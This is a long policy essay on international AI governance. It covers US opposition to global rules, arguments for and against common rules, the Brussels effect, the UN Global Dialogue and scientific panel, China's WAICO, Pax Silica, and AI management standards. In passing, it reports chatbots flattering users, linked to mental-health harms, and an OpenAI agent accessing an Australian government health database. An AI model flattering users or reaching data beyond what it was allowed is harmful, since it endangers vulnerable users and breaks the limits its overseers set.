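Vice President JD Vance gave the new administration's view in a February 2025 speech to the Paris summit, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He complained that small firms face endless compliance costs under the EU's data protection law, and that some block European users. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as an argument for "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to build new products without first asking a regulator.

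Vance still called for "international regulatory regimes", but ones that would help AI development instead of strangling it. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan was more hostile. It criticized international efforts for promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or for letting Chinese companies influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). In a speech to the Security Council that September, Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation", as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts.

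Kratsios explained his reasons more fully in New Delhi, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He said AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. In his view, a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks was held back by fear for decades. But he also announced an initiative to develop industry-led standards for AI agents, so he did not oppose all common specifications.

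The administration applies the principle of local governance selectively. Vance said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the rules on US technology companies. In April 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told an audience in Brussels that EU regulation was driving American companies away. If governance must be local, the EU is entitled to set strict rules for AI sold in Europe, even unwise ones. The wish to protect American companies explains the administration's behaviour better than a general respect for local rules.

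The Trump administration's stated position hardly changed in autumn 2026. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were about to ask the Security Council for oversight (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The next day, Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*).

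The administration made one exception within days, when it agreed with China to continue talking about AI and to set up a channel for discussing serious security incidents. Helberg had said in June that coordination on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes might be useful, but that the administration had not decided. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) suggests the exception was narrow. Within the government, a new White House task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*.

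*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of Chinese leader Xi Jinping. But the White House was not alone at the General Assembly. Hendrix reported that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, said state control over AI would give governments "the power to limit what others may create", and that Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender his country's technological future to "paranoia". Both warned against too much regulation, which is not quite the same as opposing agreements between countries.

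### Experiments and mistakes

Nobody knows yet which AI rules work best, so there is a case for trying several. US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis made the classic version of this argument in a 1932 dissent, writing that a single state could serve as a laboratory without risk to the rest of the country. Suppose five countries try five different rules, and each rule independently has a one-in-three chance of working well. There is about an 87% chance that at least one rule works, and the other countries can then copy it. If all five adopt the same rule, the chance that it works is only 33%.

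New York City's law on hiring tools was an experiment of this kind. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published a bias audit. The law lets employers decide whether their tool influences decisions enough to require an audit, so an employer that hasn't published one may be breaking the law or may be exempt. Other governments can now avoid this weakness when they write their own laws.

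But governments can learn from each other only if they can compare results. If New York measured selection rates and Colorado counted complaints, nobody could tell whose rule had reduced discrimination more. The case for experimentation therefore supports common measurements as well as different laws. Brandeis also set the condition that experiments not put other places at risk. Rules for hiring tools meet that condition, but weak rules for AI systems that can attack foreign computers do not.

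A common rule can also spread a mistake to every country. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) that the Basel agreements on bank capital did this before the 2008 financial crisis. The agreements required little capital for mortgages and highly rated mortgage securities, which encouraged banks in many countries to take similar risks at once. AI rules can also go wrong. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. A worldwide treaty based on that draft would have been harder to amend.

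Romano wanted to keep the Basel system but let countries depart from its common rules if other members reviewed the departures and monitored their effects. For AI, a common minimum would also limit the damage from a rule that was too weak, since any country could add to it, but it would not help if the minimum were too strict.

Whether one shared mistake is worse than many separate ones depends on the risk. Suppose there are ten countries and any rule has a 10% chance of a serious flaw.

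| | Ten separate rules | One common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of countries with a flawed rule | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that all ten have a flawed rule | Practically zero | 10% |
| Chance that at least one has a flawed rule | 65% | 10% |

Separate rules are safer for hiring tools, because nine countries will usually have sound rules that the tenth can copy. The last row matters most for a danger that can spread from any one country to all the others, such as an engineered virus, so a common rule is safer in that case. The figures assume that a common rule is no worse than a national one. A compromise among ten governments could well be worse, and the common rule loses its advantage if it has more than a 65% chance of being flawed.

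### Capture by large companies

Vance and Kratsios argue that safety rules protect established companies, which can more easily afford to comply and to send people to standards committees. A single global rule makes lobbying more rewarding, because a company that gets a favourable clause benefits in every market. Mensch raises a European version of the same concern when he warns about American companies owning the standards.

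There is some evidence that regulation can help large companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained market share. Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

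This study shows the effect of a demanding law, which might have been the same if only one country had adopted it. For a small exporter, five demanding national laws would be worse than one common law. National rules are also open to capture by industry. In the United States, Meta and Nvidia helped stall the plan for a federally supervised standards body, and no international negotiation was involved.

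Governments can reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers and paying for independent experts to help write the rules. They would need to do the same for national rules, so capture is a weak reason to prefer separate rules, though it does mean that who writes a common rule matters a great deal.

### Slow agreements and broken ones

The EU took about three years to adopt the AI Act after the Commission's draft, and a wider agreement would probably take longer. At the rate the UN panel estimated, AI agents would be able to handle software tasks 35 to 500 times larger after three years, so by the time negotiators finished the rules, hardly anyone might still use the systems they were written for.

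Governments can partly solve this by putting only lasting duties into the treaty, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities, and letting a technical committee revise the tests. This would give the committee considerable power, which makes capture a bigger concern. National lawmaking is not always faster than treaty-making, as the lack of a US counterpart to the AI Act shows. Diplomacy can be quick when the subject is small enough, as when the United States and China announced their incident channel at a single summit.

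Opponents also fear that an agreement would restrain only the countries that keep it. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. An AI agreement might put open societies at a disadvantage even if everyone had the same legal duties. An American company that broke the rules would risk lawsuits, leaks and press investigations. These risks would be much smaller for a secret project in a country without a free press.

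This is a powerful argument against unverifiable promises to stop or delay development. It is weaker against duties that a country would want to keep whatever its rivals did. For example, a government that makes its developers isolate dangerous tests from the internet protects its own hospitals and banks, even if another government does not do the same. Cheating by the other government would still be dangerous, but it would not be a reason to drop the precaution.

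### Rules made abroad

Voters can remove a government that passes a bad AI law, but they have much less control over a rule that dozens of governments negotiated and that their own parliament cannot change alone. Countries also want different things from AI law. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the EU's AI Act is built around fundamental rights, while China's rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". No single text could satisfy both without becoming very vague.

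A country chooses whether to join a treaty and can normally leave it. More importantly, countries without common rules may have little control over AI anyway. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Security Council meeting in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australian law could not stop that agent at its source. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* makes the same objection to Kratsios, who did not explain how sovereignty would protect Americans from a virus that someone abroad designed with AI.

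Foreign voters also have no say in what the US government arranges with American AI companies. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration was negotiating voluntary standards that would clarify who gets access to new models in the United States and abroad. An international agreement would take some control from American voters, but it could give people elsewhere more influence than they have now.

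### What the objections rule out

Most of these arguments are against countries adopting identical laws. Shared standards and incident reports are smaller commitments, and some of the objections hardly apply to them.

| Argument | Against identical laws | Against shared standards | Against shared incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries learn from different rules | Strong | Weak, since common tests make results comparable | None, since reports help countries learn |
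| One rule spreads one mistake | Strong for local harms | Strong if everyone relies on one flawed test | Weak, unless the form leaves out a kind of incident |
| Large companies shape the rules | Moderate | Strong, since companies help write standards | Weak |
| Diplomacy is too slow | Strong | Moderate, since committees are slow too | Weak |
| Only honest countries comply | Strong for costly restraint | Weak for choosing a test, strong for trusting its results | Moderate, since countries can hide incidents |
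| Voters lose control | Strong | Weak while the standards are voluntary | Weak, apart from secrecy concerns |

The main risks of a shared test are capture and mistakes that every regulator repeats. If they all rely on the same test for biological capabilities and it misses a method of making toxins, they will all pass the same dangerous model. Using two or three tests developed by different teams would reduce this risk, but it would add some cost because a company could no longer satisfy every regulator with one test.

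Incident reports fare best in this comparison. Even a partial set is useful, because a report from one country can help another even if a third hides its failures. The US government, the firmest opponent of global governance, has accepted a limited version with China. Gilbert + Tobin argue that international technical standards let each country keep its own laws and values. Opponents of a single global law can therefore consistently support both incident reporting and technical standards.

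### Consistency without an agreement: the Brussels effect

Rules sometimes become consistent across countries without any agreement between governments. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called one way this happens the "Brussels effect" and described it in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). A company that sells in the EU has to follow EU rules there, and if making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, it follows those rules everywhere. For example, the EU required phones to have a USB-C charging port from the end of 2024, and Apple switched its new iPhones worldwide in 2023.

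Bradford gives five conditions. The market must be large, its regulators must be able to enforce the rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than investment capital. Finally, the company must find it legally, technically or economically impractical to treat markets differently, which Bradford calls "non-divisibility".

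An example with invented figures shows why the last condition matters. Suppose the maker of the hiring tool would earn €500,000 a year in the EU after paying to comply there. It can follow an EU rule in all its markets, keep a separate version for Europe, or leave the EU market.

| EU rule | Yearly cost of following it elsewhere | Yearly cost of a separate EU version | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
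| Build detailed record-keeping into the software | €50,000 | €150,000 | Follow it everywhere |
| Show applicants an extra notice | €50,000 | €5,000 | Separate EU version |
| Remove the feature that most customers want | €900,000 | €700,000 | Leave the EU |

Only the first rule spreads. The third makes Europe's market less competitive and changes nothing elsewhere.

Developers can adapt some parts of an AI product to one region more easily than others. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. EU duties that affect training, such as keeping records of the data, should therefore spread beyond Europe fairly easily. But a developer can show a notice only to European users, switch off a feature for them or refuse them access. The EU is an important market of about 450 million people, but its dependence on a few foreign developers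 for the strongest models weakens its bargaining position.

How easily a company can adapt an AI product to different rules depends largely on the product's design. The maker of a medical scanner will probably build the same safety controls into every machine. Hiring software is easier to adapt because the maker can turn functions on or off for each employer. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) still thought the Brussels effect was likely for parts of the AI Act, particularly among large US companies whose systems the Act would class as high-risk.

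Evidence is mixed on whether EU rules change how companies behave elsewhere. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its customers worldwide. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and any change they made to training or testing probably affected all users of the same model. But Meta refused to sign, and it is unclear how much the signatories changed, because the code builds partly on what developers had already promised.

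Several companies have instead treated Europe separately. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, blaming the bloc's competition rules for digital platforms, and the features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. In September 2024, Meta released the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model under a licence that excluded companies based in the EU.

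These cases show that developers can divide the market, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence about the AI Act, because the companies were mostly responding to data protection and competition law. The companies also had a reason to blame regulation for delays, since they were lobbying against it. The AI Act's effect on high-risk systems is still unknown, because the EU has deferred most of the duties that apply to them. The deferral also makes companies less likely to redesign their products worldwide to comply, since the rules may change again.

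Even a strong Brussels effect cannot satisfy everyone who wants consistent rules. It works best when one law is stricter than the others in every respect. The EU requires more of the hiring tool's maker than New York does in most ways, but only New York requires an independent audit, so a company that followed EU law everywhere would still break the law in New York. The effect also gives people outside Europe no vote on the rules, which is what opponents dislike about global governance. And because it depends on the company wanting European customers, it does little about a dangerous model that a developer in another country uses only internally.

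## The case for an inclusive process, and the rival blocs

People outside Europe have no vote on EU law, and most governments have just as little control over what the United States, China or a few American companies decide about AI. Supporters of an inclusive process think common rules would be legitimate only if all countries helped write them. They also think agreements should cover both the risks of AI and access to the computers, skills and models a country needs to use and develop it.

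### Why access matters to those left out

The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, said developing countries fear falling too far behind to ever catch up. His colleague from El Salvador, Egriselda López, said some countries have strong infrastructure and research, while others still struggle with internet connections.

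Access and safety overlap more than people in this debate sometimes suggest. A health ministry that buys a diagnostic system developed abroad needs staff who can check whether it works on local patients. Without them, even a good international safety rule would be of little use. But cheap computing power does not by itself produce trained staff, so governments would have to decide how to divide money between computing and training.

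UN officials support the demand for wider participation. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, as asking for a conversation that is "global, inclusive, and grounded in evidence".

China makes a similar case. In June 2026, its government published a white paper called *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). In November, the state-run Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) argued that a few countries cannot define AI governance for all humanity. China also has an interest in this argument, since it wants to sell its AI abroad and weaken American export controls.

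### The first UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to fulfil a promise in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. Governments use it to exchange views, but it cannot make rules. López and Tammsaar chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum where all 193 member states met with companies, researchers and civil society. The agenda covered AI's opportunities, unequal access to AI, safety, human rights and oversight.

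UN secretary-general António Guterres asked for guaranteed access for developing countries, a pledge on child safety, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He also proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a related training network, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

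Before the session, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Developing countries make up about two-thirds of the UN's members, whereas anyone with the time and interest could send a submission, so the difference may partly reflect a gap between poorer and richer countries. It does not necessarily mean that governments care less about safety than their citizens do.

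In a Brookings discussion later that month, some participants saw the talks as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found them abstract. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, a month before the Swiss summit. Unless the General Assembly extends its mandate, the Dialogue will end after that session, before the scientific panel meant to inform it finishes its three-year term.

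### The scientific panel and its independence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel wrote its first report in three months. Besides giving figures on computing power, the report documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots' tendency to flatter users or agree with them. It also concluded that the AI divide comes from unequal ability to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access. A country with cheap access to a foreign model may still have no say in how the developer changes it.

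The chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. The General Assembly had also asked for a report that was relevant to policy but did not prescribe it. Leaving out recommendations makes it harder for a government to reject a scientific finding only because it dislikes the policy attached to it. The disadvantage is that the same finding can support very different policies. A government could use the figures on computing power to argue for a global fund, or for leaving frontier AI to Washington and Beijing. The panel plans shorter briefs before its next annual report, including one on how well different forms of governance work.

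Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues wrote in the title of their 8 July critique in Tech Policy Press that the report "does not establish its independence". Declining to give policy advice would not answer that criticism, because a panel can do so and still let governments or companies influence its findings. To judge the panel's independence, readers would need to know the members' financial interests, who paid for the work and who could change the drafts.

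Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought the two reports had helped different forums agree on the main risks. That agreement is useful for diplomacy, but it is weaker evidence than two unrelated assessments would be, because Bengio has a leading role in both reports.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the UN Dialogue opened. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance. The document mentions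 no safety duties for members.

The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). African countries made up 34% of the first signatories, compared with 28% of UN members, which does not support the claim by some participants in the Brookings discussion that WAICO had few African members. The participants were right that no Western power had joined.

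Eight more countries signed the agreement at the end of July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, and CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) adds Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

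WAICO's main attraction is practical help. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, as well as cooperation centres with the African Union and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN. The training would be useful but small. Even if only the other 37 founding members took part, each would get about 27 places a year.

Graylin and colleagues describe two ways to interpret WAICO. It may be a rival institution through which China can set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. Or it may complement the UN's work, since its programme closely resembles Guterres's proposed fund. Graylin thinks the first interpretation is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do. He therefore recommends that Western countries send observers and help with technical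 standards. This would give them some influence for little effort, because WAICO has not yet published a substantial work programme. However, their presence could make Chinese standards look more widely accepted than they are.

Participation may also have limited effects on safety. Although one AI safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on the subject "could have been written by me", Graylin's contacts said Chinese regulators worry mainly about information security and political content. They also said AI developers pay little attention to losing control of their systems. Cooperation against criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons may be easier to start.

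### Pax Silica and the G7

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration at the start: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information said at the time that the declaration was non-binding (MDDI (2025)).

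Ten new partners, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan, brought Pax Silica to 24 signatories in June 2026. It had 25 by August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). IANS's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026) reported that Paraguay became the 26th in October.

In June, thirty-five countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. In November, the United States and nine partners signed another declaration in San Francisco. According to Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026), they promised to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, coordinate against economic coercion and rely less on vulnerable suppliers. They also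 planned five working groups, including one on AI resilience.

Pax Silica's benefits for smaller members are still uncertain. In July, the US State Department offered funding for three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The projects would develop a system to track the origin of chips and minerals and speed up their shipment, starting with Panama's ports and customs. Several participants in the Brookings discussion questioned what Pax Silica could offer without a public plan.

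The Philippine government has agreed to host a large industrial hub under Pax Silica. More than 70 organisations oppose the project because they fear it will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The government estimates that the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. A government can sign an agreement without the support of the people it most affects, whether through Pax Silica, WAICO or the UN.

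The G7 includes only seven countries and the EU, but its leaders can invite others. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part in the Évian summit. Besides their promises on testing AI, the leaders wanted to replace isolated national rules on children's online safety with a more consistent framework. Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies at the same summit, but it remains a proposal.

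| Group | Members | Main purpose | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Exchange views on AI governance | None |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | Training, cooperation and governance | Founding agreement that members must ratify; no safety duties announced |
| Pax Silica | 26 signatories, including the US, the EU, Japan and the UK | Secure supply chains | Non-binding promises |
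| G7 | Seven countries and the EU | Coordinate policy among rich democracies | Political promises |
| Amodei's proposed coalition | Democracies, without China | Share frontier models, trade in chips and deal with security risks | Not agreed |

These groups have overlapping members. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO three weeks later, and it also signed the September appeal for control of frontier AI. Joining several groups is a sensible way for a middle-sized country to seek American chips and Chinese training without depending entirely on either country.

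### What the suspension of Anthropic's models taught allies

*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave no advance notice when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide to comply with the US order of 12 June 2026. A foreign hospital or ministry that had built a service on either model would have had to switch to another model or stop the service.

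The order may have been justified. If a model's safeguards have failed, a government that can stop it within hours protects people abroad as well as its own citizens. A decision that needed the consent of 193 countries would have come far too late. But foreign governments, even those with close relations with Washington, received no warning, could not check the evidence and had no way to appeal.

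Bitter argues that the suspension accelerated the G7 countries' efforts to depend less on the United States. He cites programmes such as the EU's InvestAI and France's quantum computing programme, PROQCIMA, but these are weak evidence of a reaction because the EU announced InvestAI in February 2025 and France started PROQCIMA in 2024. The EU also moved closer to the United States by joining Pax Silica on 25 June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents this cooperation as contributing to Europe's technological sovereignty. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

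Chinese models are one alternative, and several companies already use them or combine them with American ones. Some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numerical settings that let others run the models on their own computers. A foreign government cannot switch off a copy that a hospital has already downloaded. For the same reason, nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. New versions may become unavailable. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that China was considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models.

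An international agreement could reduce the dependence without taking away the power to act in an emergency. For example, the United States could promise to publish its criteria for a suspension, share its evidence with allied regulators and give notice when the danger allows it. None of the groups has announced such a guarantee. The "trusted partner" scheme discussed at Évian could include one, but a partner would still have to trust Washington to honour it.

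### A group that can act or one that others accept

Small groups can agree faster because fewer governments can block a decision. If each government independently had a 95% chance of accepting a proposal and all had to agree, a group of seven would have about a 70% chance of success, and a group of 193 about 0.005%. Real governments influence each other, and the UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote. But those resolutions generally do not bind countries, so a majority cannot force a major AI country to accept limits on its developers.

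The best argument for a small group is that few countries have the power to make frontier AI safer. If the computing figures are a good guide, an agreement between the United States and China would cover about 90% of the largest machines. The G7 countries could cover at most 85%, and only if they owned every machine outside China. A small group can also offer members benefits, such as access to chips, and withhold them from those that break the rules.

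By this standard, membership matters more than size. The G7, Pax Silica and Amodei's coalition include the United States but not China, while WAICO includes China but not the United States. A coalition of democracies could still apply useful rules to American developers, but its members would worry that Chinese developers were gaining an advantage. The computing figures may also understate the importance of third countries. Graylin reports that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad. The countries that host those chips would need to cooperate too.

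Supporters of a large group argue for it on practical grounds as well as fairness. Governments that helped write a rule have more reason to enforce it, which matters most for crime that can move between countries. A government that expects others to impose rules on it may build or join a rival organisation. China had few opportunities to shape the G7's work on AI, and WAICO gives it a forum of its own.

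Different tasks therefore need different groups. The United States and China would have to agree on any effective limits on frontier AI development, while a wider group should help decide how to report incidents, share benefits and protect users from sudden suspensions. A small group could also write a technical test and then give countries that adopt it a vote on later changes. One speaker in the Brookings discussion suggested a modest role for the UN, coordinating existing institutions. This would avoid another set of negotiations, but the United States and China could still ignore the UN.

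### Two sets of rules or many

Rival blocs could simplify compliance if each adopted common rules for its members. Suppose a company sells in ten countries, five in each bloc, and complying with one set of rules costs €200,000, as in the earlier example.

| Rules in the ten countries | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Ten separate sets, with no reusable work | €2,000,000 |
| Ten separate sets, with 80% of the work reusable | €560,000 |
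| Two blocs, each with identical rules | €400,000 |
| One identical set everywhere | €200,000 |

Many companies would therefore be better off with two sets of rules, but neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has harmonised its members' AI laws. The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany all belong to Pax Silica, yet the maker of the hiring tool still needs a separate compliance file for each country. The UAE Embassy summarises the June statement on AI opportunity as support for pro-innovation policy, private research and resilient supply chains, all of which governments can agree on while still requiring different audits.

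The blocs could also create new conflicts for companies. One government might refuse to buy a hiring tool that runs on a Chinese model, while a government in the other bloc might insist on a tool that Washington cannot switch off. Shared paperwork would not solve this, and the company might have to build two versions. Participants in the Brookings discussion also thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. If the agents could not work together, a company that used them to deal with suppliers in both countries would need two systems.

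For now, companies are more likely to face many national laws and a growing number of restrictions on chips and models than two sets of rules, one for each bloc. Belonging to the same bloc does not oblige countries to accept each other's test results, although doing so would save makers of regulated products more than another joint declaration would.

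## Whether a safety check done in one country can be relied on in another

Suppose the maker of the hiring tool pays a laboratory in Singapore to test it for bias, then shows the result to authorities and employers in Germany, Britain and Colorado. They can rely on it only if the countries require roughly the same thing and the test gives the same result whoever runs it. The laboratory must also be competent, and an accreditor, a body that inspects laboratories and auditors, must vouch for it. Finally, the foreign authority must be willing to accept the certificate. If any of these conditions isn't met, the maker will probably have to pay for another test.

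### Standards for managing AI

The closest thing to a shared requirement is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. *ISO/IEC 42001*, an introduction by the Estonian standards body EVS, describes the standard as a framework for how an organisation governs its AI. To earn a certificate, the maker would have to show an auditor that it assesses how the tool could affect applicants and that someone is responsible for dealing with the risks. The auditor would read records and interview staff, but would not have to run any applications through the tool. A certificate is therefore evidence that the company is organised to find a bias problem, but not that the current version of the tool is unbiased or that the model behind it is safe.

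Certificates can also be narrow. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, gained one in November 2024 for four named services, including Bedrock, through which other companies use AI models. Auditors returned a year later and found nothing to correct. If the hiring tool ran on Bedrock, an employer could learn something about Amazon's procedures from the certificate and the audit, but nothing about how the tool ranks applicants.

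It is hard to say how many organisations have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 16 standards, with about 1.47 million certificates for quality management and 97,000 for information security. It does not list ISO/IEC 42001, which was only a year old at the time.

The EU chose not to rely on the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. That standard lets an organisation largely set its own objectives and decide how much risk to accept. The AI Act protects people outside the organisation, so the EU wanted standards written around the risks to their health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission requested such standards, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing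 them.

EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first standard to appear. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Commission formally recognised it on 14 October. Article 17 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard gives companies a clearer way to meet this requirement. The hiring tool's maker can now follow the standard and gain the presumption of conformity, more than a year before the duty applies to it.

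However, EN 18286 covers only one of the ten areas. In October 2025, the standards bodies gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. The bodies hoped to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several of them are expected in April 2027, and that the Commission is drafting guidelines in case they are delayed further. If the standards arrive in April, the hiring tool's maker would have about eight months to adapt.

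On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the committee reaches its decisions (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This also matters abroad, because a foreign government will hesitate to accept a standard if it can't tell who shaped it.

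### Crosswalks between frameworks

Where countries use different frameworks, a table called a crosswalk can save some work by matching each item in one framework with the closest item in another. In October 2023, Singapore and the United States published a crosswalk between AI Verify, Singapore's toolkit for testing AI systems, and the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Singapore later published another between AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001.

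Suppose the laboratory in Singapore uses AI Verify's fairness test. The crosswalk shows the maker which part of the NIST framework covers evaluating bias and documenting the result, so the maker can use the same report for both. But the NIST framework sets no required ratio, and NIST does not certify anyone. An official in Colorado who receives the report still has to decide whether a selection ratio of 0.78 is acceptable and whether to trust the laboratory that measured it. Crosswalks therefore help with paperwork, which is the main burden in the business case, but they do not make one country's test valid in another.

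### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 countries have tried to make companies' own reports easier to compare. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, they agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima process. Brookings traces the framework for these reports to a March 2024 G7 declaration in Trento, which promised a way to monitor how companies applied the code. The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote the framework's questions and launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025.

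The questions fall under seven themes, which OECD's *Inside AI risk management* lists:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages them and protects its information
- what it publishes about its systems
- who is responsible internally, and how it handles incidents
- how it marks AI-generated content or shows where content came from
- what research and investment it supports
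- how it advances human and global interests

Organisations published 25 reports in 2025, answering mostly in free text. The Mexican university UDLAP noted that this made the reports hard to compare. One company might describe its testing programme at length, while another might give a general assurance that it tests its models.

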